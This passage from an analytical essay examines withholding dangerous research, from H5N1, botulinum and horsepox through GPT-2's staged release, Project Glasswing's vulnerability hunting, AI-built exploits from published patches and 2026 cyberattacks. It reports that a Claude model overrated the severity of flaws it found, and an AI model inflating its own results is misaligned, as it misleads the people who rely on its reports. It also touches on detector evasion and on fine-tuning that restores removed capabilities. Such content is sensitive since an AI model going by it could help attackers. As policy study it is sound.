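Anyone could read both papers in full from 22 June 2012, but for the next seven months the leading laboratories still did no such experiments, solely because of the pause. In April, Yong had expected the dispute to slow the research by only a few months. The papers were delayed by roughly that long, but the experiments were delayed for longer.

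The pause also prevented new findings that somebody would later have to withhold, which redacting existing papers could not do. Osterholm wrote that Fouchier already had a further result that would raise the same questions. The pause was easier to arrange than secrecy because relatively few laboratories did this work and they depended heavily on public money. NIH and other US agencies also promised to respect it. But it did not bind anyone who had not signed, and it would not have stopped a secret weapons programme.

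### The rules that followed

The board had proposed a system for reviewing dual-use research in 2007. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that the government had still given no official response when the H5N1 dispute began. It then acted within months, and US rules have since changed repeatedly:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2012 | Federal agencies must review the dual-use risks of research they fund on 15 dangerous germs and toxins |
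| February 2013 | The health department sets conditions for funding experiments that make H5N1 spread between mammals, and in August adds another bird flu, H7N9 |
| September 2014 | Institutions that receive federal money must also review such research |
| October 2014 | The government stops funding certain experiments on flu and two coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS |
| December 2017 | The health department adopts a wider review for viruses that could cause a pandemic |
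| May 2024 | A single policy combines the rules on dual-use research and pandemic viruses |
| May 2025 | A presidential order suspends federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind |
| July 2026 | A new policy replaces the earlier ones and bans such funding |

The 2012 policy applied if a project involved one of the 15 agents and could have one of seven effects, such as making a germ spread more easily. It would have applied to both H5N1 projects before they started. If an agency could not reduce the risk in other ways, it could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research or refuse to fund it. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute for infectious diseases, said NIH had found fewer than ten existing projects that needed further measures. Ebright welcomed the policy but objected that nobody independent would check the agencies' decisions.

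The 2013 framework went further for H5N1. To get funding, researchers had to show, among other things, that the virus could arise in nature, that no safer experiment would answer the question, and that they expected to share the findings widely. The last condition addressed the problem of 2011. An experiment whose results could not be published would not qualify for funding, so the government now made the decision about publication before the research began instead of at the end.

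The funding stop of 2014 had a different cause, a series of accidents at US government laboratories. Staff had mishandled anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1. None of these accidents involved deliberately enhanced viruses, but they made people less willing to trust laboratories that worked on them. The stop lasted about three years, far longer than the delay to the H5N1 papers. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had served on the board, wrote in the summer of 2014 that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research (Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*).

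The current restrictions began with a presidential order in May 2025. The following month, NIH ended its support for dangerous experiments in certain foreign countries and started suspending others. On 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which bans federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. Gain of function means giving an organism a new or stronger property, which can be harmless, so the scope of the ban depends on how the policy defines "dangerous".

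That definition uses nearly the same seven effects as the 2012 policy, but it covers any biological agent instead of a list of 15, if the research could seriously harm society. The harm can come from the information alone. When it's unclear whether a project meets the definition, a new independent body has to review it before an agency can fund it. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Federal agencies probably could not fund either of the 2011 experiments under this policy.

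Microbiologists' objections resemble those of 2012. The American Society for Microbiology said that the categories were too broad and that stopping the research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy still allows work on essential vaccines and treatments. How restrictive it is will depend largely on the agencies' guidance, which was due by 17 November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept on hold the projects that officials had already flagged, until the guidance and the review body were in place.

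The ban does not cover purely private research, though institutions that receive federal money must report such work, and officials are considering wider rules. It also generally does not cover designing a dangerous organism on a computer if nobody proposes to make it. Journals still decide what to publish, and the policy only suggests that editors consider a stricter review. The policy does not create the system for sharing sensitive details that the board asked for, so editors who received a paper like Fouchier's from a privately funded team abroad would face much the same choice as in 2011.

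## Did restricting results or materials work elsewhere in the life sciences?

Both H5N1 papers came out in full, so they can't show what happens when life scientists withhold something. In October 2013 a California laboratory announced a new type of botulinum toxin, the most poisonous substance known, without publishing the toxin's genetic sequence. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, including Paul Keim and Michael Osterholm from the H5N1 board, wrote in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use* (2013) that they knew of no earlier life-science paper that had left out data for security reasons.

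The public got the sequence after 14 months, but federal scientists waited longer for the bacterium that makes the toxin, and the delay in sharing the bacterium probably did more harm.

### The botulinum toxin

Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health found a new botulinum toxin, which it named type H, in a sample from a baby with botulism. In the team's tests, the antitoxins for the seven known types did not work on it. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, the team planned to keep the genetic sequence secret so that nobody could make the toxin before an effective antitoxin existed. The Journal of Infectious Diseases waived its rule that authors must deposit their sequences in a public database.

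The secrecy was Arnon's idea. California's health department told the media that federal agencies had asked for it, and later admitted that this was wrong, as NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) reported. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, confirmed for the federal government that it had not recommended withholding the sequence. Officials had wanted something else:

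| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ask Arnon for the bacterium |
| May 2012 | Officials from several federal agencies ask him again at a meeting |
| October 2013 | Arnon's team publishes its papers without the sequence |
| January 2014 | CDC receives the bacterium |
| December 2014 | Scientists led by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publish the genome |
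| June 2015 | CDC and the University of Wisconsin report that an existing antitoxin works |

The agencies wanted to test the government's stockpiled antitoxins. In September 2012 an NIH official wrote to Arnon that if Arnon was willing only to exchange more letters, the official would "simply declare defeat". Arnon also refused requests from other specialists. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School asked for the sequence and says Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel pointed out that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories diagnose patients. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin complained that nobody could check whether the toxin was new.

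Arnon worried that someone might demand the sequence under California's public records law, or that hackers might steal it. To keep it secret, his team deleted sensitive emails and kept the sequence off its computers' hard drives.

When CDC finally had the bacterium, it and its Wisconsin partners found that the current antitoxin completely blocked the toxin in mice. Susan Maslanka, who led the work, told CIDRAP that the California team had used an older military antitoxin, which may have been weaker. This removed the main reason for secrecy. The FDA scientists, who had sequenced the bacterium themselves, knew of CDC's early results when they published the genome in *Draft Genome Sequence of Bivalent Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060* (Gonzalez-Escalona, Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues, 2014). Rummel was one of their co-authors. However, *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a 2018 review,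 reports that antitoxins neutralise the toxin much less efficiently than they do the standard types.

Withholding caused the whole 14-month delay, because nobody could find the sequence independently without the bacterium. When the California laboratory published its own complete genome, *Closed Genome Sequence of Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060 Type Bh* (Dover, Barash and colleagues, 2021) still described this strain as the only one known to make the toxin.

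No one knows whether the delay prevented any harm. Rummel doubted that the sequence alone would let anyone make a dangerous weapon. One of the journal's reviewers thought the risk serious enough to justify withholding the information for a year or two, until countermeasures existed, but wanted all of it published after that. The reviewer wrote that a paper without the sequence had little value for medicine or defence.

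The harm from withholding the bacterium is easier to estimate. CDC published its antitoxin results 17 months after it received the bacterium. If it had received the bacterium by the end of 2011 and worked at the same speed, it would have published them in about May 2013, five months before Arnon's papers appeared. If it could have used the same antitoxin then, the original papers could have included the sequence. Arnon had a much weaker security reason for withholding the bacterium from government laboratories that already handled such bacteria than for withholding the sequence from the public. Withholding the bacterium probably prolonged the uncertainty that made the secrecy seem necessary.

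Keim made a similar criticism in a commentary that CIDRAP summarised. He approved of leaving out the sequence but thought other laboratories should have received the bacterium sooner, perhaps before publication. He also thought Arnon's team could have shared the sequence in confidence under legal agreements, and suggested that a neutral third party hold such data or that the secrecy expire on a set date. The California department replied that there had been no immediate threat, so it chose to proceed carefully.

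### Horsepox and the unilateralist's curse

Arnon could keep his secret because he controlled the only source. David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta, by contrast, had built the extinct horsepox virus from commercially made DNA, and they wanted to publish. Horsepox does not make people ill, but it is related to the smallpox virus, whose known stocks are in two secure laboratories, one in Russia and one in the United States. The experiment suggested that someone could recreate the smallpox virus too.

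Two leading journals rejected the paper before PLOS ONE published it in January 2018, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018). Journals reject papers for many reasons, so the rejections may not have been attempts to withhold it. They did little to keep people from learning that the experiment could be done. Evans had described it at a WHO meeting in November 2016, and Tonix, the company that paid for it, had announced it in March 2017, months before the details came out.

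Experts disagreed about how much the published details of horsepox synthesis would help a wrongdoer. Noyce and Evans argued in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018) that talented scientists could work from earlier publications without their synthesis paper, and that the work demanded advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall likewise expected in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* that the work would stay difficult after publication, which would rule out some kinds of wrongdoer. Inglesby objected in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (2018) that the synthesis paper lowered the technical hurdles to making smallpox. These claims are compatible, because a paper can make the work easier and still leave it difficult.

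Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the "unilateralist's curse". Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone. Even if they all want what is best, their judgements will differ, and the person most optimistic about the step decides for the rest.

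Suppose that publishing a certain paper would do more harm than good, and that each journal has a 20% chance of failing to see this. If the scientists can try *N* journals, then:

*chance of publication = 1 − 0.8^N*

If each journal's editor independently has a 20% chance of making a mistake, the chance that at least one does is 49% with three journals and 89% with ten. Real editors read the same arguments and consult some of the same reviewers, so their mistakes overlap and the chance rises more slowly.

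As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person demand stronger evidence when more people could act. In one version of their model, someone deciding alone should go ahead if the step looks beneficial at all. If four people can each go ahead, each should wait until the step looks better than neutral by one standard deviation of the errors in their estimates. They admit that people may not be able to discuss the decision first when the information itself is the danger.

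The calculation assumes that publication is harmful. When it is beneficial, having many possible publishers keeps one timid editor from blocking it. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, makes a similar objection and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice. Horsepox is at most a possible example of the curse, since nobody has shown that publishing the paper did more harm than good. Noyce and Evans were also less isolated than the word "unilateralist" suggests, because four Canadian federal agencies had reviewed the paper at their request. But the model covers only people who care about the common good, and Tonix had a commercial interest in the work.

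Objections may also fade after the first publication. In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had made vaccinia, another relative of the smallpox virus, in the same general way. Koblentz (2020) wrote in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that hardly anyone reacted.

The curse also works in reverse, when any one person can block something that everyone else thinks is worthwhile. The botulinum case resembles this, because the most cautious person held the only strain. GPT-2 was closer to the horsepox case, because most groups with a copy kept it private, but any one of them could make it public.

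### What restrictions cost other researchers

None of these cases shows what would have happened without restrictions. Two economic studies come closer, because each compares restricted research materials with similar ones that were free to use.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied human genes. The publicly funded Human Genome Project posted each gene's sequence online within 24 hours. Celera, a competing private company, released its own draft of the genome in 2001. Celera controlled 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total, for up to two years, until the public project sequenced them too. Anyone could look at Celera's data, and academics could use it for non-commercial research. But nobody could pass it on, and companies had to negotiate a licence before they sold anything based on it. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access,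 knowing that the data would soon be free.

By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in the same year. Diagnostic tests were available for 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others. This comparison is unfair to Celera, because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes first. Williams adjusted for earlier interest in each gene and ran two further tests.

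In one, she followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased once they became free. In the other, she looked only at Celera's genes and compared the 1,047 that became free in 2002 with the 635 that became free in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which group a gene would fall into, so which genes were restricted for the extra year was close to random. The second group soon attracted as many new papers a year as the first. But at the end of the data, scientists still knew less about what its genes did, and the gap was consistent with a full year of lost research that had not been made up. Overall, Williams estimated the loss of later research and products at 20 to 30%.

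The other study concerns laboratory mice. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two methods of engineering mice, called Cre-lox and Onco. Its licence required scientists to report their progress every year, limited their freedom to share mice, and gave DuPont a share of the income from later products. In 1998 and 1999 NIH persuaded DuPont to drop these terms for academic research. Scientists who used knock-out mice had never faced such terms, because the University of Utah did not enforce its patent on them.

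Murray, Aghion and colleagues (*Of Mice and Academics*, 2009) matched 2,171 kinds of mice with the papers that first described them and counted later citations to those papers. They used knock-out mice and mice that had mutated naturally to estimate what would probably have happened to citations without the agreements. Compared with citations for those mice, citations for the Cre-lox and Onco mice rose by about 30% after a short adjustment period. That means the old terms had suppressed about 23% of the research (1 − 1 ÷ 1.3), which is close to Williams's figure. The increase was 22% in the first three years and 43% after that, so the benefit of openness took time to build up.

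Most of the new research came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had never cited a particular mouse before rose by 38%, while citations by earlier users showed a 13% rise that could have been chance. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) explains that an established laboratory could keep using mice it already had, whereas a new one would hesitate to pay for access to try an odd idea. In the published version of the study, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) also found that scientists did not create fewer new engineered mice after the agreements, so in this case relaxing the terms did not remove the incentive to invent.

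In both studies, fairly mild restrictions that hid almost nothing prevented about a quarter of the work that would otherwise have followed. That is encouraging for someone who wants to slow a dangerous technology, but the lost work was mostly medical research. The studies observed only people whom society had no reason to stop, so the same figure measures both how well the restrictions held people back and how much useful knowledge was lost. Licence terms also deter law-abiding laboratories much more than criminals, so a restriction of this kind could prevent just as much useful research and provide no protection. Only real secrecy, as in the botulinum case, could have kept out somebody willing to ignore a contract.

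A restriction does not always slow research this much. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that patents had no important effect on later work. One plausible reason is that patents are public, whereas Celera controlled the data itself. Williams also warned that her Celera study does not show that the world would have been better off without the company. After Celera announced its plans, the public project moved its planned finish from 2005 to 2003, and the earlier finish may have been worth more than the lost research.

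### Tiered access and missing data

Keim's idea of a neutral keeper for sensitive data has since been put into practice. In October 2025 Science published a study in which Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues used AI to design altered versions of toxins and other harmful proteins on a computer. They tested whether the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders would still recognise them. Some programs missed many of the designs, and their developers released improvements before the paper appeared.

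The paper describes the findings openly but leaves out the most sensitive data and code. A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, keeps these and sorts them into tiers by potential danger. Researchers who want them must identify themselves, state their purpose and accept conditions on use. This is roughly the system that the US government failed to build for the H5N1 papers, though it serves a single study. The people who build defences also received what they needed before the public heard of the problem, which avoided the worst feature of the botulinum case.

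The developers of some biological AI models have restricted what the model learns instead of who can use it. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, published the weights of its DNA model Evo 2 in 2025, after leaving viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. Research so far suggests that further training can restore at least part of the missing ability in an open-weight model.

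### Laboratory skill and copyable files

How well withholding works depends on what a recipient still needs after getting the withheld item, and on how many other people could supply it:

| Withheld item | Skill needed to use it | Physical materials | Who else could supply it | Copyable as a file? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulinum bacterium | high | the bacterium itself | nobody, at first | no |
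| Its genetic sequence | high | a specialised laboratory | anyone with the bacterium | yes |
| H5N1 methods | high | virus samples, animals, a secure laboratory | a few flu laboratories | yes |
| Horsepox methods | high | made-to-order DNA, a virus laboratory | a few virus laboratories | yes |
| Engineered mice | moderate | living animals | other laboratories, with much work | no |
| AI model weights | low | chips, owned or rented | several companies, with an equivalent model | yes |

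Much of biology's protection comes from the hands-on skill it requires. Noyce and Evans say that every modern methods section omits details that experts take for granted, so a newcomer who has the paper still has a lot to learn in the lab. AI papers can leave similar gaps, as Connor Leahy found when his copy of GPT-2 turned out badly. Someone who has a model's weights avoids this problem, because the developer has already used the necessary skill to produce them.

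Governments and laboratories can control physical materials. A scientist who couldn't get a suitable engineered mouse had to spend at least 18 months developing one, according to Murray and colleagues. Possessing the smallpox virus is a crime in Canada and some other countries, and WHO recommends that nobody outside the two authorised laboratories hold more than 20% of its genome. Noyce and Evans conclude that governments should regulate such products rather than try to stop the technology behind them. That advice is harder to follow for AI. Governments can restrict the sale of chips, the nearest equivalent to a controlled material, but the same chips run harmless programs, and people can rent them from abroad.

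Files also spread differently from organisms. Somebody posted Meta's LLaMA weights online, where anyone could download them. Bacteria and mice reproduce, but a thief can't post them online and needs a laboratory to keep them alive. The botulinum sequence was a file too, which is why Arnon kept it off his hard drives, but anyone who obtained it would still have needed a laboratory and the skill to use it.

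A developer that keeps its weights secure controls the only copy of its model, much as Arnon controlled the only strain. His rivals had no other source of the toxin, but an AI developer's rivals can train a model that does the same job. This is mainly how withheld AI models have lost their lead, though a shortage of laboratory data may have protected AlphaFold 3's lead on antibodies.

The cost of entry is falling in both biology and AI, but faster in AI. Noyce and Evans report that the price of making genes fell about 250-fold in ten years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold yearly gain for AI algorithms. At those rates, a group facing a price 100 times what it can afford would be able to pay after about eight years in gene synthesis and two and a half in AI. The gap is probably wider in practice, because biologists also need skill and a secure laboratory, and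 neither gets cheaper nearly as fast as DNA.

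## What was done with the time?

A head start reduces harm only if defenders can improve their protection before it ends. The main technical defence against GPT-2 was software that recognised machine-written text, but OpenAI finished its nine-month release without a detector it considered good enough to use alone. For Claude Mythos Preview, the defence was repairing faulty software, but Anthropic and its partners found flaws much faster than people could fix them.

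### When does a delay help defenders?

Shevlane and Dafoe proposed a way to judge whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain little if they would have discovered the knowledge anyway, could have learned it from one another, or can't apply it. Defenders gain most if they didn't already know about the danger, if somebody will work on a defence, and if a good defence exists and is easy to put in place.

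Software flaws usually meet these conditions. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system. Shevlane and Dafoe expected much AI misuse to be more like the lock problem, because it exploits social habits that people need. Criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and colleagues can't easily stop recognising one another by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

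Withholding a capability for three months can prevent harm if defenders need two months to build and install a defence. If no defence exists, the delay only postpones the harm. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown graduates who copied GPT-2, criticised OpenAI's delay by comparing it with software security, where researchers often withhold details of a flaw for only about a month. But a month is enough there because flaws can be patched quickly. If readers need years to become warier of what they see online, OpenAI's nine-month delay was too short to help them much.

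In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. She argues that governments can't contain a given level of capability forever, because the cost of reaching it keeps falling, but that they can use the buffer to train the operators of critical infrastructure, get the best AI models into defensive software, and plan how to recover from a major attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also contrasts controlling AI capabilities with making society more resilient to them.

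Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases for months or years, which Toner supports. Researchers can also lengthen it without secrecy, by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier so that preparation starts sooner. Toner warns that the buffer may still be too short. The buffer for hacking had already shrunk by July 2026, according to AISI's measurements of how far open-weight models trailed closed ones.

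### GPT-2: studying the threat and detecting the text

Solaiman and colleagues recount that OpenAI gave four research organisations access to GPT-2's larger versions under legal agreements that took extensive negotiation. The University of Oregon studied the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how detectable its writing remained after further training on specialised text.

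Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed articles written by GPT-2. OpenAI reported in August 2019 that 72% of one group of readers judged them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the best GPT-2 samples for that test. In a follow-up with automatically produced text, readers often noticed mistakes but explained them away, and they cared more about whether a story seemed plausible than whether it was accurate.

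The Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing. Each version produced propaganda that matched its ideology, so an extremist group with the weights could have done the same.

These studies made the threat clearer, but protection depended largely on detection. OpenAI tested several detectors on equal numbers of real and synthetic texts, so guessing would have scored 50%:

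| Detector | Synthetic text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier based on words and word pairs | smallest GPT-2 | 88% |
| Simple classifier | full GPT-2 | 74% |
| Simple classifier | full GPT-2, limited to the 40 likeliest next words | 93% |
| Full GPT-2, not trained as a detector | GPT-2, limited to the 40 likeliest next words | 83–85% |
| RoBERTa, another language model, trained as a detector | full GPT-2 | about 95% |

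Text was harder to detect when it came from a larger model or was generated with fewer limits on word choice. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews and left the detector unchanged, detection accuracy fell to 76%.

OpenAI thought a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. That sounds excessive until one considers how rare synthetic text may be. Suppose a website receives a million articles, 1% of them synthetic, and its detector is equally accurate on both kinds:

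| Accuracy | Synthetic articles flagged | Real articles wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

At 95% accuracy, about five out of six flagged texts would have been written by humans. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the final release that its best detector was not accurate enough to use alone.

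A detector that misses a lot of machine-written text can still be useful if it almost never flags human writing. Middlebury found that Grover's detector missed most of the text from its extremist models but recognised nearly all human writing as human. If such a detector flags even 1 or 2% of the posts from one network of accounts, moderators have good reason to investigate. Platforms can also look at when accounts post and which network addresses they share. Large platforms were already doing this, and they didn't need GPT-2 to do it.

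Vanya Cohen, Gokaslan's partner, objected that withholding GPT-2 slowed countermeasures more than it slowed copying. This was partly right. Detectors trained on text from small models did worse on text from large ones, and until May, outsiders without a partnership had the weights of only the smallest GPT-2. But OpenAI then published samples from all four sizes, and its best detector was built on RoBERTa, which detected generated text better than GPT-2 models of the same size. After May, the missing weights mainly hindered people who wanted to study the effects of an attacker training the full model further.

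Attackers could adapt too. Shevlane and Dafoe note that when Grover's developers removed the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless they trained the detector on many new examples. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering. OpenAI acknowledged this risk but published its detector to help research.

There is little evidence that GPT-2 was misused. OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and found a few explicit plans for misuse but nobody writing code to carry them out. By November it considered less skilled attackers a less immediate threat than before. It could not monitor criminal groups or governments nearly as well, and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Still, the Brown copy had by then been available for about ten weeks without any visible widespread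 abuse, so the earlier months of withholding probably prevented little harm.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions favour defenders most in software. Project Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to search their own software, while Anthropic used it to scan open-source projects. Anyone can read the code of these projects, and volunteers often maintain them.

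About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic did not say how many of these flaws the partners had confirmed, disclosed and fixed. A few partners gave their own figures. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

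In October Anthropic raised the total to at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). It based this on a survey of only some partners, and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. Verified flaws have been confirmed, but not necessarily repaired.

The record for open-source software is much fuller. The November figures below come from the dashboard Anthropic (2026) maintains. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May totals for reports and patches in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

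| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The two middle rows for May cover only flaws the model rated high or critical. Anthropic also sent maintainers many reports that no outside firm had checked. The November figures include findings from other Claude models.

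By 2 November, two days before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The backlog is large even allowing for reports that needed no patch because maintainers judged them harmless or mistaken, and for repairs Anthropic may have missed because nobody announced them. Anthropic also counts only patches that arrived after its report, according to its *About this dashboard*.

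Most of the delay came from human work. Six security firms had to reproduce and check the findings before Anthropic reported them. Maintainers, who were already receiving many poor AI-written reports, then took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. Some asked Anthropic to slow down.

Companies fixing their own code moved faster, even with a weaker model. In three weeks, business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Being able to change their own code without waiting for a volunteer seems to have mattered more than having the best model.

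Critics have doubted both the number of fixes and the quality of the findings. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, put the number of fixes at only 217 in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Poireault (2026) reported the same number in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. VulnCheck took it from Anthropic's public list of individual findings, which Anthropic updates only occasionally and where it reveals details only after a waiting period. VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, so 217 is probably too low.

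VulnCheck's evidence about quality is stronger. More than 1,600 findings were duplicates, and Anthropic withdrew another 419. The developers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor, and had yet to assess nine. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Counts of "serious" flaws based on the model's own ratings are therefore likely to be too high.

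Epoch AI avoided some of these problems by counting published flaws at 21 notable organisations. The number of high and critical flaws was about 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times that level in May. Companies usually publish a flaw when they release a fix, so this rise is decent evidence that defenders were repairing more software.

It is weaker evidence that they needed Mythos Preview to do so. Epoch AI cautioned that spending on the search had also jumped, through Anthropic's credits and Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had already found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity.

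Anthropic also needed the time to build safeguards. On 2 June, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It released Claude Fable 5 a week later, so either the work was nearly finished or Anthropic had accepted a lower standard.

Later results suggest the safeguards worked well. In a test The Hacker News reported in October, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 hacking tasks at the first prompt. With the permissions Anthropic gives to approved attack testers, the same model completed 34 of the 50. Safeguards protect people whose software nobody in Project Glasswing examined, so building safeguards may have been the best use of the two months. But they have no effect on models that other companies let people download.

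### Late updates and missing defenders

A patch protects users only once they install it, and publishing it can show an attacker where the old version is weak. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this risk by giving the open-weight model GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model produced working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took at most 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing, though the whole project cost more than $100,000.

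The model failed against Google's Chrome browser, though the researchers spent a similar amount on it. Its attacks on the newest Firefox versions also depended on a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. The experiment shows that finding flaws faster can create new risks if updates don't speed up as well, but not that every published fix is dangerous.

Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but an attacker who builds an attack in two days can still have several days to use it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until users can install them. This is also withholding, but it lasts only days and ends with users protected.

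Ordinary disclosure is much slower. People who find software flaws normally give maintainers 90 days before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. A maintainer who learned of a flaw on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview would have had until 6 July to fix it, almost four weeks after Fable 5 came out. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, which is about as long as an average serious flaw takes to patch and left defenders no time to find the flaw first or to distribute the update.

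Most defenders were also outside the programme. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. The new partners included operators of power, water and healthcare services, which the programme had barely covered before. They had the model for only a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, so the 200 or so partners were at most about one in a thousand of those. That fraction understates the programme's reach, because a fix by one large supplier can protect millions of customers. But those customers still have to install the fix, and many organisations run software that no partner makes.

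Governments also lost some of the time. In late June, 11 weeks after Mythos Preview became public knowledge, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called for urgent preparation. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep AI hacking abilities away from malicious people. Axios reported that infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations.

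### The attacks of autumn 2026

Reported attacks rose sharply in the autumn. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked increase since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026).

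Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, discusses why people began to speak of a "Black October". In late October, developers disclosed critical flaws in the programming language PHP and in GitLab, a service for managing code. Soon afterwards, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals over a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert doesn't treat the Binance case as good evidence of a new danger, because such exchanges suffered large thefts long before AI could help.

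Open-weight models probably contributed to the rise. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, shortly before the rise began, and the British agency reported that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models. But the agency also found attackers using illicitly resold access to other models, which keeping weights closed would not have prevented. Nobody has published a count of attacks by model. Some of the increase in reports may also come from organisations looking harder for intrusions.

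The British agency judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. If so, most victims had neglected known precautions, and searching for unknown flaws could not have helped them much.

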